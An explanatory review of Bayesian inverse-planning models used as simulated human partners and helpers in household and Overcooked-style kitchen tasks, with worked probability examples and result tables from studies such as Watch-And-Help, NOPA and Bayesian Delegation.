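# Bayesian inverse-planning agents as simulated human partners in household and kitchen tasks

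## Simulated partners and inferring goals from actions

A simulated partner is a program that plays the human's part when researchers train or test an AI helper. It lays the table or chops the tomato while the helper, a second program, tries to assist. The helper can use inverse planning to work out what would be useful. This method infers a goal from how likely the observed actions would be if the actor were planning for each possible goal. People often make similar inferences. For example, a guest who sees the host take two forks from a drawer might infer that the host is setting the table for two, and fetch two plates. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the wider ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and use them to predict what others will do.

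### Why a program stands in for a person

Researchers use simulated partners partly to save money and time. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on robots in smart homes, notes that household simulators allow training at scale and cut the cost of real-world experiments. Simulation can also supply far more data than sessions with people. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) trained the goal-guessing part of a home assistant on 6,000 episodes of a program doing chores alone, while its trial with people had 40 episodes and 10 participants. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game and kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen after discarding the bad ones.

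A simulated partner also starts every test equally inexperienced, while a person's experience with one helper changes how they act with the next. Carroll and colleagues noticed that players learned a helper's habits within a single game. Some helpers kept trying to take one route out of a cramped kitchen even when a player was blocking it, and the players learned to stand clear.

Recordings of people are also cheap and repeatable, but they cannot react. In a replayed video, the user does the same thing whatever the assistant says. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built simulated users in *Interactive Visual Gym* for this reason. Safety is another reason to use simulation when the real trials would take place near frail people. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends simulation as a low-risk first stage that provides necessary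 evidence for moving on to laboratory trials but does not prove reliability in a real home. It seems right to treat most results in this field the same way.

Much of the work uses one of two settings. The first is VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments in which agents move household objects. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) extended it to several agents at once in a version called VirtualHome-Social, which has seven apartments. At each step, an agent can take actions such as walking up to a metre, opening a cupboard, or grabbing or putting down an object, and it has 167 actions to choose from on average. In Watch-And-Help, an agent sees only what is in the same room and not inside a closed container, so it spends much of each task searching. A household goal is a set of goal predicates, which are statements about the desired final state, with counts. For example,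 one predicate might require any two plates to be on the dinner table, and another might require one wine glass to be there.

The other setting is Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game from 2016, which researchers have simplified to small grids. In Carroll and colleagues' version, two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then dish up the soup and serve it, as often as they can in the time allowed. In *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the chefs chop tomatoes and lettuce and deliver a single finished dish in as few steps as possible. Each step of the recipe, such as chopping the tomato, is a sub-task. Everyone sees the whole kitchen, so nobody has to search. The task is difficult because chefs cannot walk through each other, carry only one object at a time, and in some kitchens stand on opposite sides of a counter, where neither can finish the dish alone.

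### Where the inverse planning sits

The simulated human often has no theory of mind, even when a paper's abstract mentions both a "human-like agent" and "theory of mind." Inverse planning can be in the simulated partner, in the helper, or in a model of an onlooker who takes no part in the task, and a result about one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others.

Each of Wang and colleagues' chefs infers which sub-tasks the others have taken on and picks its own work to fit. More precisely, it keeps probabilities over task allocations, which assign every agent to a sub-task. A helper tested with such a chef therefore has a partner that interprets the helper's movements. In NOPA, only the helper makes inferences. The simulated resident does its chores, and the helper guesses the resident's goal from its actions.

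An onlooker does not act on its inferences. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, apply inverse planning to videos of a person searching a VirtualHome apartment to answer questions about that person's goal or belief. The same algorithm can serve in more than one role. The chefs of Wang and colleagues update their probabilities using only what everyone in the kitchen can see, excluding each chef's private information about its own intention. A spectator could therefore make the same inferences, so it was natural to compare them with the judgements of human spectators.

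Alice, the simulated partner in Watch-And-Help, does no inverse planning. The researchers give it a goal, and it plans forward with a limited search, replanning at every step. It tracks where objects might be, but not what its helper's goals might be. The original helpers did no inverse planning either; a trained neural network inferred the goal from a demonstration. Other simulated partners don't use a planner. Carroll and colleagues trained one to imitate recorded human moves, and Zheng and colleagues prompt a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to play a user with a given level of skill and of trust in AI.

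### From actions to goals

The method uses four concepts. A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment, including where every person and object is, what is chopped and what is open. An *action*, a, is one move, such as a step to the left. A *goal*, g, is what the actor is trying to bring about. An *action value*, Q_g(s,a), measures how well an actor with goal g can expect to do after taking action a in state s and then acting sensibly. A planner must compute these values separately for every goal under consideration.

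The next piece is a rule that turns values into behaviour. The usual choice is the softmax rule:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, take the exponential for each available action and divide by the total. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the actor chooses its best action. At β = 0 the actor moves at random, and as β grows the best action takes almost all of the probability. (A minus sign in front of β, as Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, write it, means only that Q stands for a cost.)

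So far this is a forward model: given a goal, it predicts actions. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(g | actions so far) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Here P(g) is the probability of the goal before anyone has moved, and each further action multiplies in one more factor.

Suppose a cook is equally likely to want the tomato or the lettuce and has two possible moves. The cook steps towards the tomato. That step is worth 2 units more than the alternative if the goal is the tomato, and 2 units less if it is the lettuce. With β = 1, a tomato-seeking cook takes the step with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a lettuce-seeking cook takes it with probability 0.12. Observing the step therefore raises the probability that the goal is the tomato from 0.5 to 0.88. A second such step, updated with the same two probabilities, raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.25, the step probabilities are 0.62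 and 0.38, so the probability of the tomato rises only to 0.62 after one step and 0.73 after two.

| β | Chance that the cook steps the wrong way | Tomato after one step | Tomato after two steps | Steps needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 1 |

The second column shows what each β assumes about people. Setting β = 1 assumes that a cook in this position goes the wrong way about one time in eight. If real cooks make more mistakes than the model assumes, it becomes overconfident. At β = 2, a single absent-minded step makes it 98% sure of the wrong vegetable. A low β makes the model less sensitive to slips but slower to infer the goal, and if a helper needs six steps to be confident, the cook may already have chopped the tomato. The same β also does not transfer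 from one kitchen to another. It multiplies Q, so doubling all the Q values has the same effect as doubling β.

A treasure-hunt study by Ying and colleagues gives some evidence of how much people allow for others' mistakes. Participants could watch another player for a small penalty or explore for themselves for a larger one. Across the game's levels, how long they watched had a correlation of 0.83 with the predictions of a model built on the softmax rule. People watched slightly longer than the model predicted, and the researchers suggest that they were allowing for the possibility that the other player's last move was a mistake. That could mean people assumed a lower β than the modellers chose, but extra caution about acting would produce much the same result.

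The softmax rule also wrongly treats each error as independent of the last. A cook who mistakenly remembers that the lettuce is next to the tomatoes will walk the wrong way at every step, and the simple model will count each step as new evidence that the cook wants a tomato. The standard fix is to infer the actor's goal and beliefs together, as Zhang and colleagues do.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a person who leaves an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The detour is evidence that the walker prefers Japanese food, once the model accounts for their not knowing beforehand that the restaurant was closed. Out of 20 hypotheses, the inverse-planning model assigned 48% probability to the ranking Japanese,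 Chinese, Mexican. Two methods that prompted a language model without explicit inverse planning became more confident that the walker preferred Chinese food.

The amount of computation grows with the number of possible goals. Two vegetables need two sets of action values. The five types of chore in NOPA allow 661 goals, and an exact calculation would have to plan for each. Gelpí and colleagues name this as the main limit of Bayesian inverse planning, which predicts human judgements well in small worlds but is hard to run in large ones.

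### Speedup

Household studies usually measure a helper's usefulness by speedup, which is the number of steps the partner needs alone divided by the number needed with the helper, minus one. If a chore takes 60 steps alone and 40 with help, the speedup is 60/40 − 1 = 0.5. If it takes 30 with help, the speedup is 1, meaning the chore is done twice as fast. If the helper gets in the way and the chore takes 80 steps, the speedup is −0.25. In NOPA, a helper that knew the true goal from the start achieved a speedup of 1.29, which would reduce a 60-step chore to about 26 steps.

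The numerator of speedup is the number of steps the partner needs alone, so an inefficient simulated partner makes every helper look better. Suppose the simulated resident needs 80 steps where a person would need 60, and the pair finishes in 40 either way. The speedup is then 1 with the simulated resident and 0.5 with the person. Speedup also doesn't measure mess. When Puig and colleagues removed the rule that made their NOPA helper put unneeded objects back, speedup hardly changed, but the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

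### Three kinds of match with people

"Human-like" can mean that a program makes the same judgements about others as people do, takes the same actions, or has the same effect on a helper's results. Researchers test these in different ways.

To test their model's judgements, Wang and colleagues showed 45 people short scenes of two chefs at work, asked how likely each chef was to be on each sub-task, and compared the answers with the model's probabilities. To test actions, researchers compare a person with a program in the same position. Zheng and colleagues did this with 45 participants in a simulated kitchen and found that the resemblance varied by measure. Simulated users' remarks were about as long as people's (a similarity of 0.89), but simulated users spoke to the assistant far more often (a similarity of 0.05). To test effects, researchers check whether a helper scores the same with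 the program as with people, or at least whether the better helper still scores higher. In NOPA, three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the simulated resident. The score of NOPA's own helper also did not differ significantly between the two, but with ten test episodes only a large difference would have been detectable.

A program can match people's judgements about what a chef is doing and still not act as people do. For example, it may move about the kitchen more efficiently than any person. Wang and colleagues compared their model with human spectators but never with human cooks.

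A simulated partner that acts like a person may still affect a helper differently. Viewers who watched the simulated partner Alice and real people do the same chores alone rated them about equally human. But Alice and people behaved differently when a helper had the wrong goal. Alice and the helper could spend the rest of the episode moving one wine glass back and forth, whereas a person noticed the conflict, dealt with the other objects first and came back to the glass later. That helper had a higher success rate with people than with Alice. The solo chores could not have revealed this difference because they never required Alice to give way.

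A simulated partner that predicts people poorly can still be good enough to train on. The imitation model that Carroll and colleagues used for training predicted real players much less accurately than it predicted the program standing in for them in tests. With 60 real players, helpers trained with this model still did clearly better than helpers trained only with other programs in three of the five kitchens, and about equally well in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers guess that people adapted to the other, stubborn helpers and so raised their scores, which the imitation program could not do.

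The choice of simulated partner seems to matter more when the partner makes more of its own decisions. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), the simulated humans mostly carry out an assistant's instructions, and changing the language model that played them changed each assistant's result by at most 3 tasks out of 36. Zheng and colleagues' simulated cooks make their own plans and decide whether to take advice. The same small assistant, before any training, succeeded in 33% of episodes when one version of a model played the user and in 64% when the next version did.

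## Models of observers and helpers before 2020

In early tests of inverse planning, participants watched a figure move around a screen and judged its goal, and researchers checked whether a model gave the same answers. These tests did not involve any helping.

### Watching a dot in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot crossing a maze with three marked places, A, B and C. The researchers told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. Partway through, the animation paused and participants rated how likely each destination was.

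A wall stood between the alien and its two possible goals, the letters A and B, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. An alien that walks around a solid wall could be heading for either letter. If it walks around a wall that has a gap, B is less likely, because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut. People made this inference, rating A nearly twice as likely as B at a point where the latest moves fitted both equally well.

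The researchers compared four models of what people assume about the alien. In a further experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In another, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings.

| What the model assumes | Where is it going now? | Where was it going earlier? | Which route will it take next? |
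|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with at most one stop before it | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single assumption worked best in all three experiments. The simple rule in the last row, which uses only the latest move, did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. On most paths any sensible method gives the same answer, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence for inverse planning. The stronger evidence comes from the mazes with a gap, where the simple rule failed and people used the whole path.

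The best-fitting rationality parameter β also depended on the model. For the same people and animations, it was 0.5 with one fixed goal and 2 with a goal that could change. A model with one fixed goal has to treat every detour as a mistake, so it fits best with a low β, which assumes that the actor makes more mistakes. A low β can therefore mean that the model leaves out some of the actor's goals, rather than that the actor is careless. The same would apply to a kitchen helper whose model of people left out a goal such as washing a pan.

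Unlike the aliens, which could see the whole maze, a cook can't see inside a closed fridge. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied agents with a limited view by having people judge their beliefs as well as their desires. In one scene, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck from the office but walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no such truck appeared in the scene.

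The model reproduces this by representing the student's beliefs as probabilities for where each truck is, and updating them as more comes into view. Across 73 scenes and 16 participants, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Removing parts of the model lowered both correlations. When the student already knew where every truck was, they fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, because this version could not represent a mistaken belief. When walking took no effort, they fell to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A rule that used only the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to people's ratings, nearly matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but not on desires (0.62).

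In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out from a walker's path where three hidden food carts must be. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61. This seems the better test, because people appeared to reason about the walker's mind even though the question wasn't about it.

Within a single type of scene, however, the model's finer predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The researchers also dropped five of their original 78 scenes from the analysis because the student's path made no sense for a rational person, though such behaviour is fairly common in real kitchens.

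A bigger problem for anyone who wants to turn the model into a helper is that these correlations measure agreement with onlookers, who could be wrong. Baker and colleagues note that people may assume others act rationally even when they don't. The model would then match observers' judgments while describing the actor badly. That is fine for a theory of observers, but a helper needs to know what the cook actually wants.

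### Recognising help

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended the method to goals about another agent's goal. Their 20 participants watched a small figure and a large one move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The small figure wanted to reach one of these, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large figure's moves never failed, and it could push the small figure and, in half the scenarios, a boulder. Participants judged whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one.

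The model defines helping through the large figure's reward:

reward = ρ × (small figure's expected reward) − (cost of the large figure's own move)

The number ρ is the weight the large figure gives to the small figure's goals. It is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Pushing, clearing a boulder and stepping aside can all count as help, because the definition doesn't depend on any particular movement.

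To infer whether one figure is helping or hindering another, the model puts one plan inside another. It first computes how the small figure would move for each possible goal, the flower or the tree. It uses those predictions to plan for a large figure that wants to help or hinder. It then applies Bayes' rule to the movements of both figures, so that an onlooker who knows neither goal can infer the two together. The nesting could in principle continue, with the small figure planning around the large figure's plans for it, but the model stops after one level. The small figure plans as if others move more or less at random, with a preference for moves that take little effort.

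Each of the 24 scenarios had four stopping points, which made 96 clips. The table compares the model with a rule that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures.

| Judgement about the large figure | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| It wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| It is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| It is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

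Visual cues worked slightly better for recognising that a figure wanted an object, but much worse for telling help from hindrance. The cue rule also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 on scenarios with a boulder after it was fitted to those without one.

The model's judgments differed from people's in a case where the small figure was one step from the room with the flower, and the large figure pushed it in before leaving for the tree. People took the push as clear evidence of helping. Under the model it was not, because the small figure was nearly there anyway and the push took more effort than it saved. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, which their model also leaves out. A program that used this definition of help would skip small courtesies that people notice.

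### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

The large figure in *Help or Hinder* plans as if it knew what the small one wanted. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) drops this assumption. The user picks a goal from a known list, and the helper sees the situation and the user's actions but not the goal. The helper, rather than an onlooker, now does the inverse planning, and it has to act on its guess.

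The helper updates its goal probabilities with Bayes' rule after each user action. It starts by assuming that the user follows the softmax rule, then can adjust this picture as it records what the particular user does. To choose its own action, it averages over the goals:

H(s,a) = Σ P(g | actions so far) × Q_g(s,a)

The sum runs over all goals g, and Q_g(s,a) is how well things should go if the helper takes action a and the goal is g. Suppose fetching a tomato saves the cook three steps if the cook wants it and adds five if the cook wants lettuce. If the probability that the cook wants the tomato is 62%, the expected saving is 0.62 × 3 − 0.38 × 5, or −0.04 steps, so the helper does nothing. At 88%, the expected saving is about 2 steps, so the helper fetches the tomato.

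Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete in general, which places it in a class of problems widely believed to need impractical amounts of computation. Their proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late. When users are competent, accept useful help and lose nothing from useless help, they proved that a simple short-sighted rule performs close to a helper that knows the goal. The rule scores each action as if all doubt about the goal would vanish one step later, so it assigns no value to an action that would only reveal the goal, such as asking a question.

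Twelve computer science graduate students tested the method in two games. In the kitchen game, a student had to cook one of eight dishes using six ingredients on two shelves, with only one shelf door open at a time. The helper could open doors, fetch, mix and heat, but not pour, because pouring is irreversible. One version of the helper estimated the value of its actions by simulating how the user would continue. Users took 1,175 actions in total with this version, against 3,188 for an ideal user working alone, an average saving of 64%. A version that waited until one dish was much more likely than the rest saved 54%.

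The comparison with an ideal user probably understates the benefit, because real students working alone would have wasted some moves. But the count leaves out the helper's own actions, so it isn't a speedup in the usual sense. It also doesn't show how much of the reduction came from inferring the goal, since a helper that fetched ingredients at random would have reduced the count too. The other game, in which students walked through a grid of rooms while the helper opened doors for them, did include a random baseline. The helper cut their actions by 51% to 55%, compared with 25% for opening doors at random and 78% for a helper that knew the destination.

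Fern and colleagues also built simulated users from the students' recorded actions, to test slower versions of the helper that looked further ahead. In the door game, looking further ahead raised the saving from 54% to as much as 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. They note that the gain was unsurprising, because the helper planned with the same user model that generated the user's moves. It would not have had that advantage with a real person. In the kitchen, looking further ahead made no significant difference even with simulated users.

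Their method assumes that the user ignores the helper. Some students kept to a fixed route whatever the helper did, but others were more flexible. Users who adapt could mislead the helper, because it would treat a detour through an open door as evidence about their destination.

People don't necessarily like help that saves actions. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) found that goal inference improved both the team's results and people's opinion of them.

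### One imagined planner for two cooks

A helper can avoid endlessly nested predictions by assuming that the user ignores it, but this assumption doesn't fit two cooks who are both trying to cooperate. If each cook predicts what the other predicts, the reasoning has no natural end. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) uses joint planning instead. Each agent imagines a single planner that controls the whole team, works out what that planner would have everyone do, and carries out its own part. It uses the rest of the plan to predict what the others will do.

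Suppose two cooks meet at a doorway wide enough for one. The imagined planner considers pairs of moves, one for each cook, and in the good pairs one cook goes while the other waits. If one cook is carrying finished soup and the other is empty-handed, the planner sends the cook with the soup first. Both cooks can reach this answer separately, without signaling or reasoning about each other's reasoning.

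When two cooks at a door are both empty-handed, the two good plans, in which one or the other goes first, are equally valuable. If each cook picks a plan at random, half the time they will both go or both wait, so they need to watch each other to break the tie. If one steps back, inverse planning can assign a much higher probability to the plan in which the other goes first. It can also show whether a cook is cooperating at all, since stepping back is likely under a joint plan but unlikely for a cook who only wants to get through the door. Wang and colleagues later built joint planning into their Overcooked chefs.

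With five possible moves per cook, the method must consider 25 combinations for two cooks and 125 for three. It also works only if the partner is solving roughly the same problem. A cook who waits for a partner to follow the obvious plan may wait a long time if the partner has not thought of it.

### Helpers trained with copies of themselves

Helpers that learn by practice can have the same problem. In self-play, a program trains with a copy of itself, and the two develop shared habits, such as always moving clockwise around the counter. Carroll and colleagues found that such helpers did very well in Overcooked with their own copies but much worse with a program that imitated people. Population-based training, in which several programs learn together, had a similar weakness.

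Self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. Cooperative games lack this guarantee because a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players. If a person circles the counter in a different direction from the helper's training partners, both lose time, and training a helper only with copies of itself doesn't prepare it for that.

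Carroll and colleagues' remedy was to train the helper with an imitation partner too. This partner makes the moves that people tended to make in similar situations, without inferring anything about the helper. Helpers trained this way did significantly better with the imitation partner than self-trained helpers did, though the advantage was smaller with real people. The researchers attributed the improvement to the helper adapting to its partner's play.

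They repeated the comparison with a planning algorithm in place of a trained helper. Planning with a human model also beat assuming a perfect partner, but only when the planner had the exact model controlling its partner. Fern and colleagues noticed the same advantage in their simulations. This suggests that a helper can score well with a simulated partner mostly because its designers gave it the correct model of that partner's behavior.

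The 2019 scores are now out of date. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four helpers with 25 people, and in one ring-shaped kitchen the best helper scored higher than an expert human partner did. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence because this helper was the best of four.

The imitated partners have stayed in use longer than the scores. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still used them to play the human in three kitchens, and cites later studies as confirming that they reproduce human coordination there. That claim deserves some caution, because the imitation model used for training predicted real players poorly in 2019.

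Training a helper with varied partners doesn't ensure that it will adapt to what a partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a helper that had trained with a range of partners who were all good at making onion soup. When its partner wanted to make tomato soup, the helper still added onions to the pot, which produced worthless mixed soups. A helper that inferred goals could have recognized the partner's goal from the tomatoes, if its designers had included tomato soup among the possible goals.

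## Bayesian Delegation in the kitchen, 2020

The chefs in *Too many cooks* all know the recipe, but they can't talk and have never worked together, so two of them may reach for the same tomato. They infer who is doing what using a method that Wang and colleagues call Bayesian Delegation. Because the chefs both infer and cook, they could serve as simulated partners or as helpers.

### Recipes and allocations

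A recipe is a set of sub-tasks, each of the form Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Merging a tomato with the knife chops it, merging the chopped tomato with a plate puts it on the plate, and merging the full plate with the delivery square finishes the dish. Merge does not specify who should do the work or, if both objects can move, where they should meet.

Sub-tasks have preconditions that partly determine their order. For example, a tomato must be chopped before it can be plated. The simplest recipe, a single tomato, has only one possible order: chop, plate, deliver. The second recipe puts a tomato and a lettuce on separate plates and has six sub-tasks. The third is a salad, with both foods on one plate. Once both foods are chopped, the cooks can combine them and then plate them, or plate either one and add the other. Any of these orders works if both cooks follow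 it, but they can get in each other's way if they follow different ones.

If cooks A and B have a tomato and a lettuce to chop, there are four possible task allocations: A takes the tomato and B the lettuce, A takes the lettuce and B the tomato, both take the tomato, or both take the lettuce. With a third cook, there are eight. Two cooks may need to share a task if a counter divides the kitchen, since one may have to pass the tomato to the other to chop.

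### Inferring who is doing what

A chef starts with a prior probability for each allocation. Any allocation that includes an unavailable sub-task gets zero. The rest follow this rule:

P(ta) ∝ Σ 1/V_T(s)

Here ta is a task allocation, V_T(s) is the estimated cost of finishing sub-task T from the current state s (roughly the number of steps needed), and the sum runs over the sub-tasks in the allocation. An allocation with sub-tasks of 4 and 6 steps has a weight of 1/4 + 1/6, or about 0.42. An allocation with sub-tasks of 8 and 12 steps has half that weight.

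Because the rule adds reciprocals, it favours allocations that get at least one job finished soon. A 2-step job paired with a 20-step job has a weight of 0.55, slightly more than the 0.50 for two 4-step jobs, even though the second pair would be finished 16 steps earlier.

The chef then updates these probabilities as the cooks move. It uses the softmax rule to work out how likely each cook's move would be if that cook were on its assigned sub-task, and multiplies the results:

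P(moves | s, ta) = P(A's move | s, A's sub-task) × P(B's move | s, B's sub-task)

Suppose the four allocations start out equally likely, and a cook steps towards a food with probability 0.88 if working on that food and 0.12 if working on the other. For simplicity, these probabilities are the same whether the cook works alone or shares the job. Cook A steps towards the tomato while B does nothing informative. Then B steps towards the lettuce.

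| Allocation | Before anyone moves | After A's step | After B's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tomato, B lettuce | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| A lettuce, B tomato | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Both tomato | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Both lettuce | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A's step is good evidence about what A is doing but no evidence about whether B will join in, so splitting the work and sharing a task each still have a total probability of 0.50. B's step distinguishes the two, raising the probability that A is on the tomato and B is on the lettuce to 0.77.

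At every time step, the chef picks the most probable allocation and acts as if it were true. It does this even when that allocation has a probability of 0.44 and another is just as likely, whereas Fern and colleagues' helper could hold back when the evidence was weak. The prior would normally break this tie, since one of the two allocations would usually be quicker.

A chef also infers its own sub-task from this public history, ignoring what it was trying to do a moment ago. This helps the chefs agree, because chefs who reason from the same evidence tend to settle on the same allocation. If each kept its private intention, two chefs who both meant to chop the tomato could both persist. They may still disagree, because each estimates the action values separately and the estimates involve some randomness. As a side effect, a chef that steps aside to let another pass treats that step as evidence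 about its own sub-task.

Wang and colleagues plotted these probabilities for a salad in a kitchen with a narrow passage. For the first seven steps, only the two chopping jobs were available, and both chefs were unsure who should chop the lettuce. Their probabilities then converged. Later, without any signal or prior agreement, both chefs dropped the option of plating the lettuce first and settled on plating the tomato, then adding the lettuce to it.

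Whenever a sub-task is finished or a new one becomes available, the chef discards its accumulated evidence and computes a new prior from the current state of the kitchen. If A finishes chopping while B is halfway to the lettuce, B's earlier steps count only indirectly, because B is now closer to the lettuce and the prior gives more weight to quick sub-tasks. These resets also prevent a chef from learning that a particular partner likes to do the chopping.

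### Planning the next move

Once a chef has chosen an allocation, it has to choose a move for its sub-task. If the other cook is on a different sub-task, the chef predicts how that cook would move if everyone else stood still, treats those moves as part of the environment, and plans the best route around them. It doesn't consider that the other cook may be planning around it too, so two chefs in a passage could both step aside at once.

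If both chefs are on the same sub-task, each uses Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' joint planning, which plans as if a single planner controlled both of them. This leads the chefs to pass food across a counter, although nothing in the program describes passing and they can't hand objects to each other directly. The tomato reaches the knife sooner if one chef puts it on the counter and the other picks it up, so the joint plan has them do that.

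Both kinds of planning need action values, which the chefs compute with bounded real-time dynamic programming. This algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each state's value and simulates possible futures until the two estimates are close. The optimistic estimate starts from the distance straight through the counters, and the pessimistic one from the walking distance around them.

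Each time step carries a penalty of 1 unit, and moving adds another 0.1. A step away from a target is therefore about 2.2 units worse than a step towards it, because it has to be retraced. The chefs' rationality parameter β was 1.3, so they treat a step towards the target as about 17 times as likely as a step away. This makes a step stronger evidence than in the worked example, where the ratio was about 7.

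Each chef allows for mistakes when it interprets the other chefs' actions, but always takes the best action its own planner finds. A helper that practised with one would therefore see few of the mistakes that people make.

The 2020 Bayesian Delegation program was also too slow to cook with a person in real time. A simulation with two chefs took roughly three hours on one processor core, even though each run was limited to 100 steps.

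### Tests with two and three chefs

Wang and colleagues tested the method in three kitchens. The objects start in the same places, and only the counters differ. In the first, an open kitchen, the cooks can walk freely between the two sides. In the second, they must go through a narrow gap or pass things across the counter. In the third, a counter divides the room completely, and each cook stays on one side.

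The researchers compared Bayesian Delegation with four other agents:

- **Uniform priors** starts with every available allocation equally likely, then updates as usual.
- **Fixed beliefs** has the same informed prior as Bayesian Delegation but never updates it from what the others do.
- **Divide and conquer** rules out any allocation in which two cooks share a sub-task.
- **Greedy** takes the sub-task it can finish fastest and ignores what the others are working on.

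All of them received the list of sub-tasks. Standard reinforcement learning methods that had to learn the whole recipe by trial and error never succeeded within the researchers' computing budget.

Each team consisted of copies of one agent and ran 20 times, with different random seeds, in each of the nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. A shuffle is a move that undoes the previous one, such as stepping right after stepping left.

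| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Sub-tasks completed | Shuffles | Steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks completed | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 | 92% | 1.6 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 | 91% | 5.0 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 | 67% | 4.9 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62% | 12.0 |

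Bayesian Delegation was the fastest agent in teams of two and three. Wang and colleagues emphasise that its performance did not suffer when a third cook joined. That is an achievement in a small kitchen, where three of the other four agents slowed down. But the third cook saved only 0.8 steps, or about 2%, which is well within the standard errors.

The Greedy and Divide and Conquer agents did badly partly because they cannot represent two cooks sharing a sub-task. In the divided kitchen, where every recipe requires passing, they almost always reached the 100-step limit. In the other kitchens, they averaged about 57 steps, compared with 38 for Bayesian Delegation, so sharing is useful even when the cooks could manage without it.

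### How much comes from the prior

Comparisons with the two closest agents suggest that Bayesian Delegation benefits more from its informed prior than from inference based on watching the other cook. With two cooks, removing the prior but keeping the inference added 15 steps, while removing only the inference added 2.3. The 2.3-step difference is about the size of its own standard error if the runs were independent. The results for each kitchen and recipe show the same pattern.

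| Kitchen | Recipe | Bayesian Delegation | Fixed beliefs | Uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Tomato | 25.6 | 29.4 | 26.9 |
| Open | Two plates | 33.5 | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| Open | Salad | 53.8 | 50.1 | 84.0 |
| Narrow gap | Tomato | 20.3 | 20.8 | 30.6 |
| Narrow gap | Two plates | 44.6 | 43.4 | 70.1 |
| Narrow gap | Salad | 48.6 | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| Divided | Tomato | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Divided | Two plates | 41.5 | 42.7 | 48.9 |
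| Divided | Salad | 30.9 | 35.8 | 50.5 |

Bayesian Delegation was faster than fixed beliefs in six of the nine combinations, slower in two and tied in one. The largest difference was 9 steps, for the salad in the kitchen with a narrow gap, where each average had a standard error of about 7.

The prior probably does so well because it already contains much of what the chef would learn by watching. A cook who has been walking towards the lettuce is now near it, so a chef that only looks at distances will assign the lettuce to that cook. The agent's beliefs also reset every time somebody finishes a sub-task, which favors the informed prior. It gives the agent a sensible guess at once, while an agent with uniform priors may need several steps of evidence to work out who is doing what.

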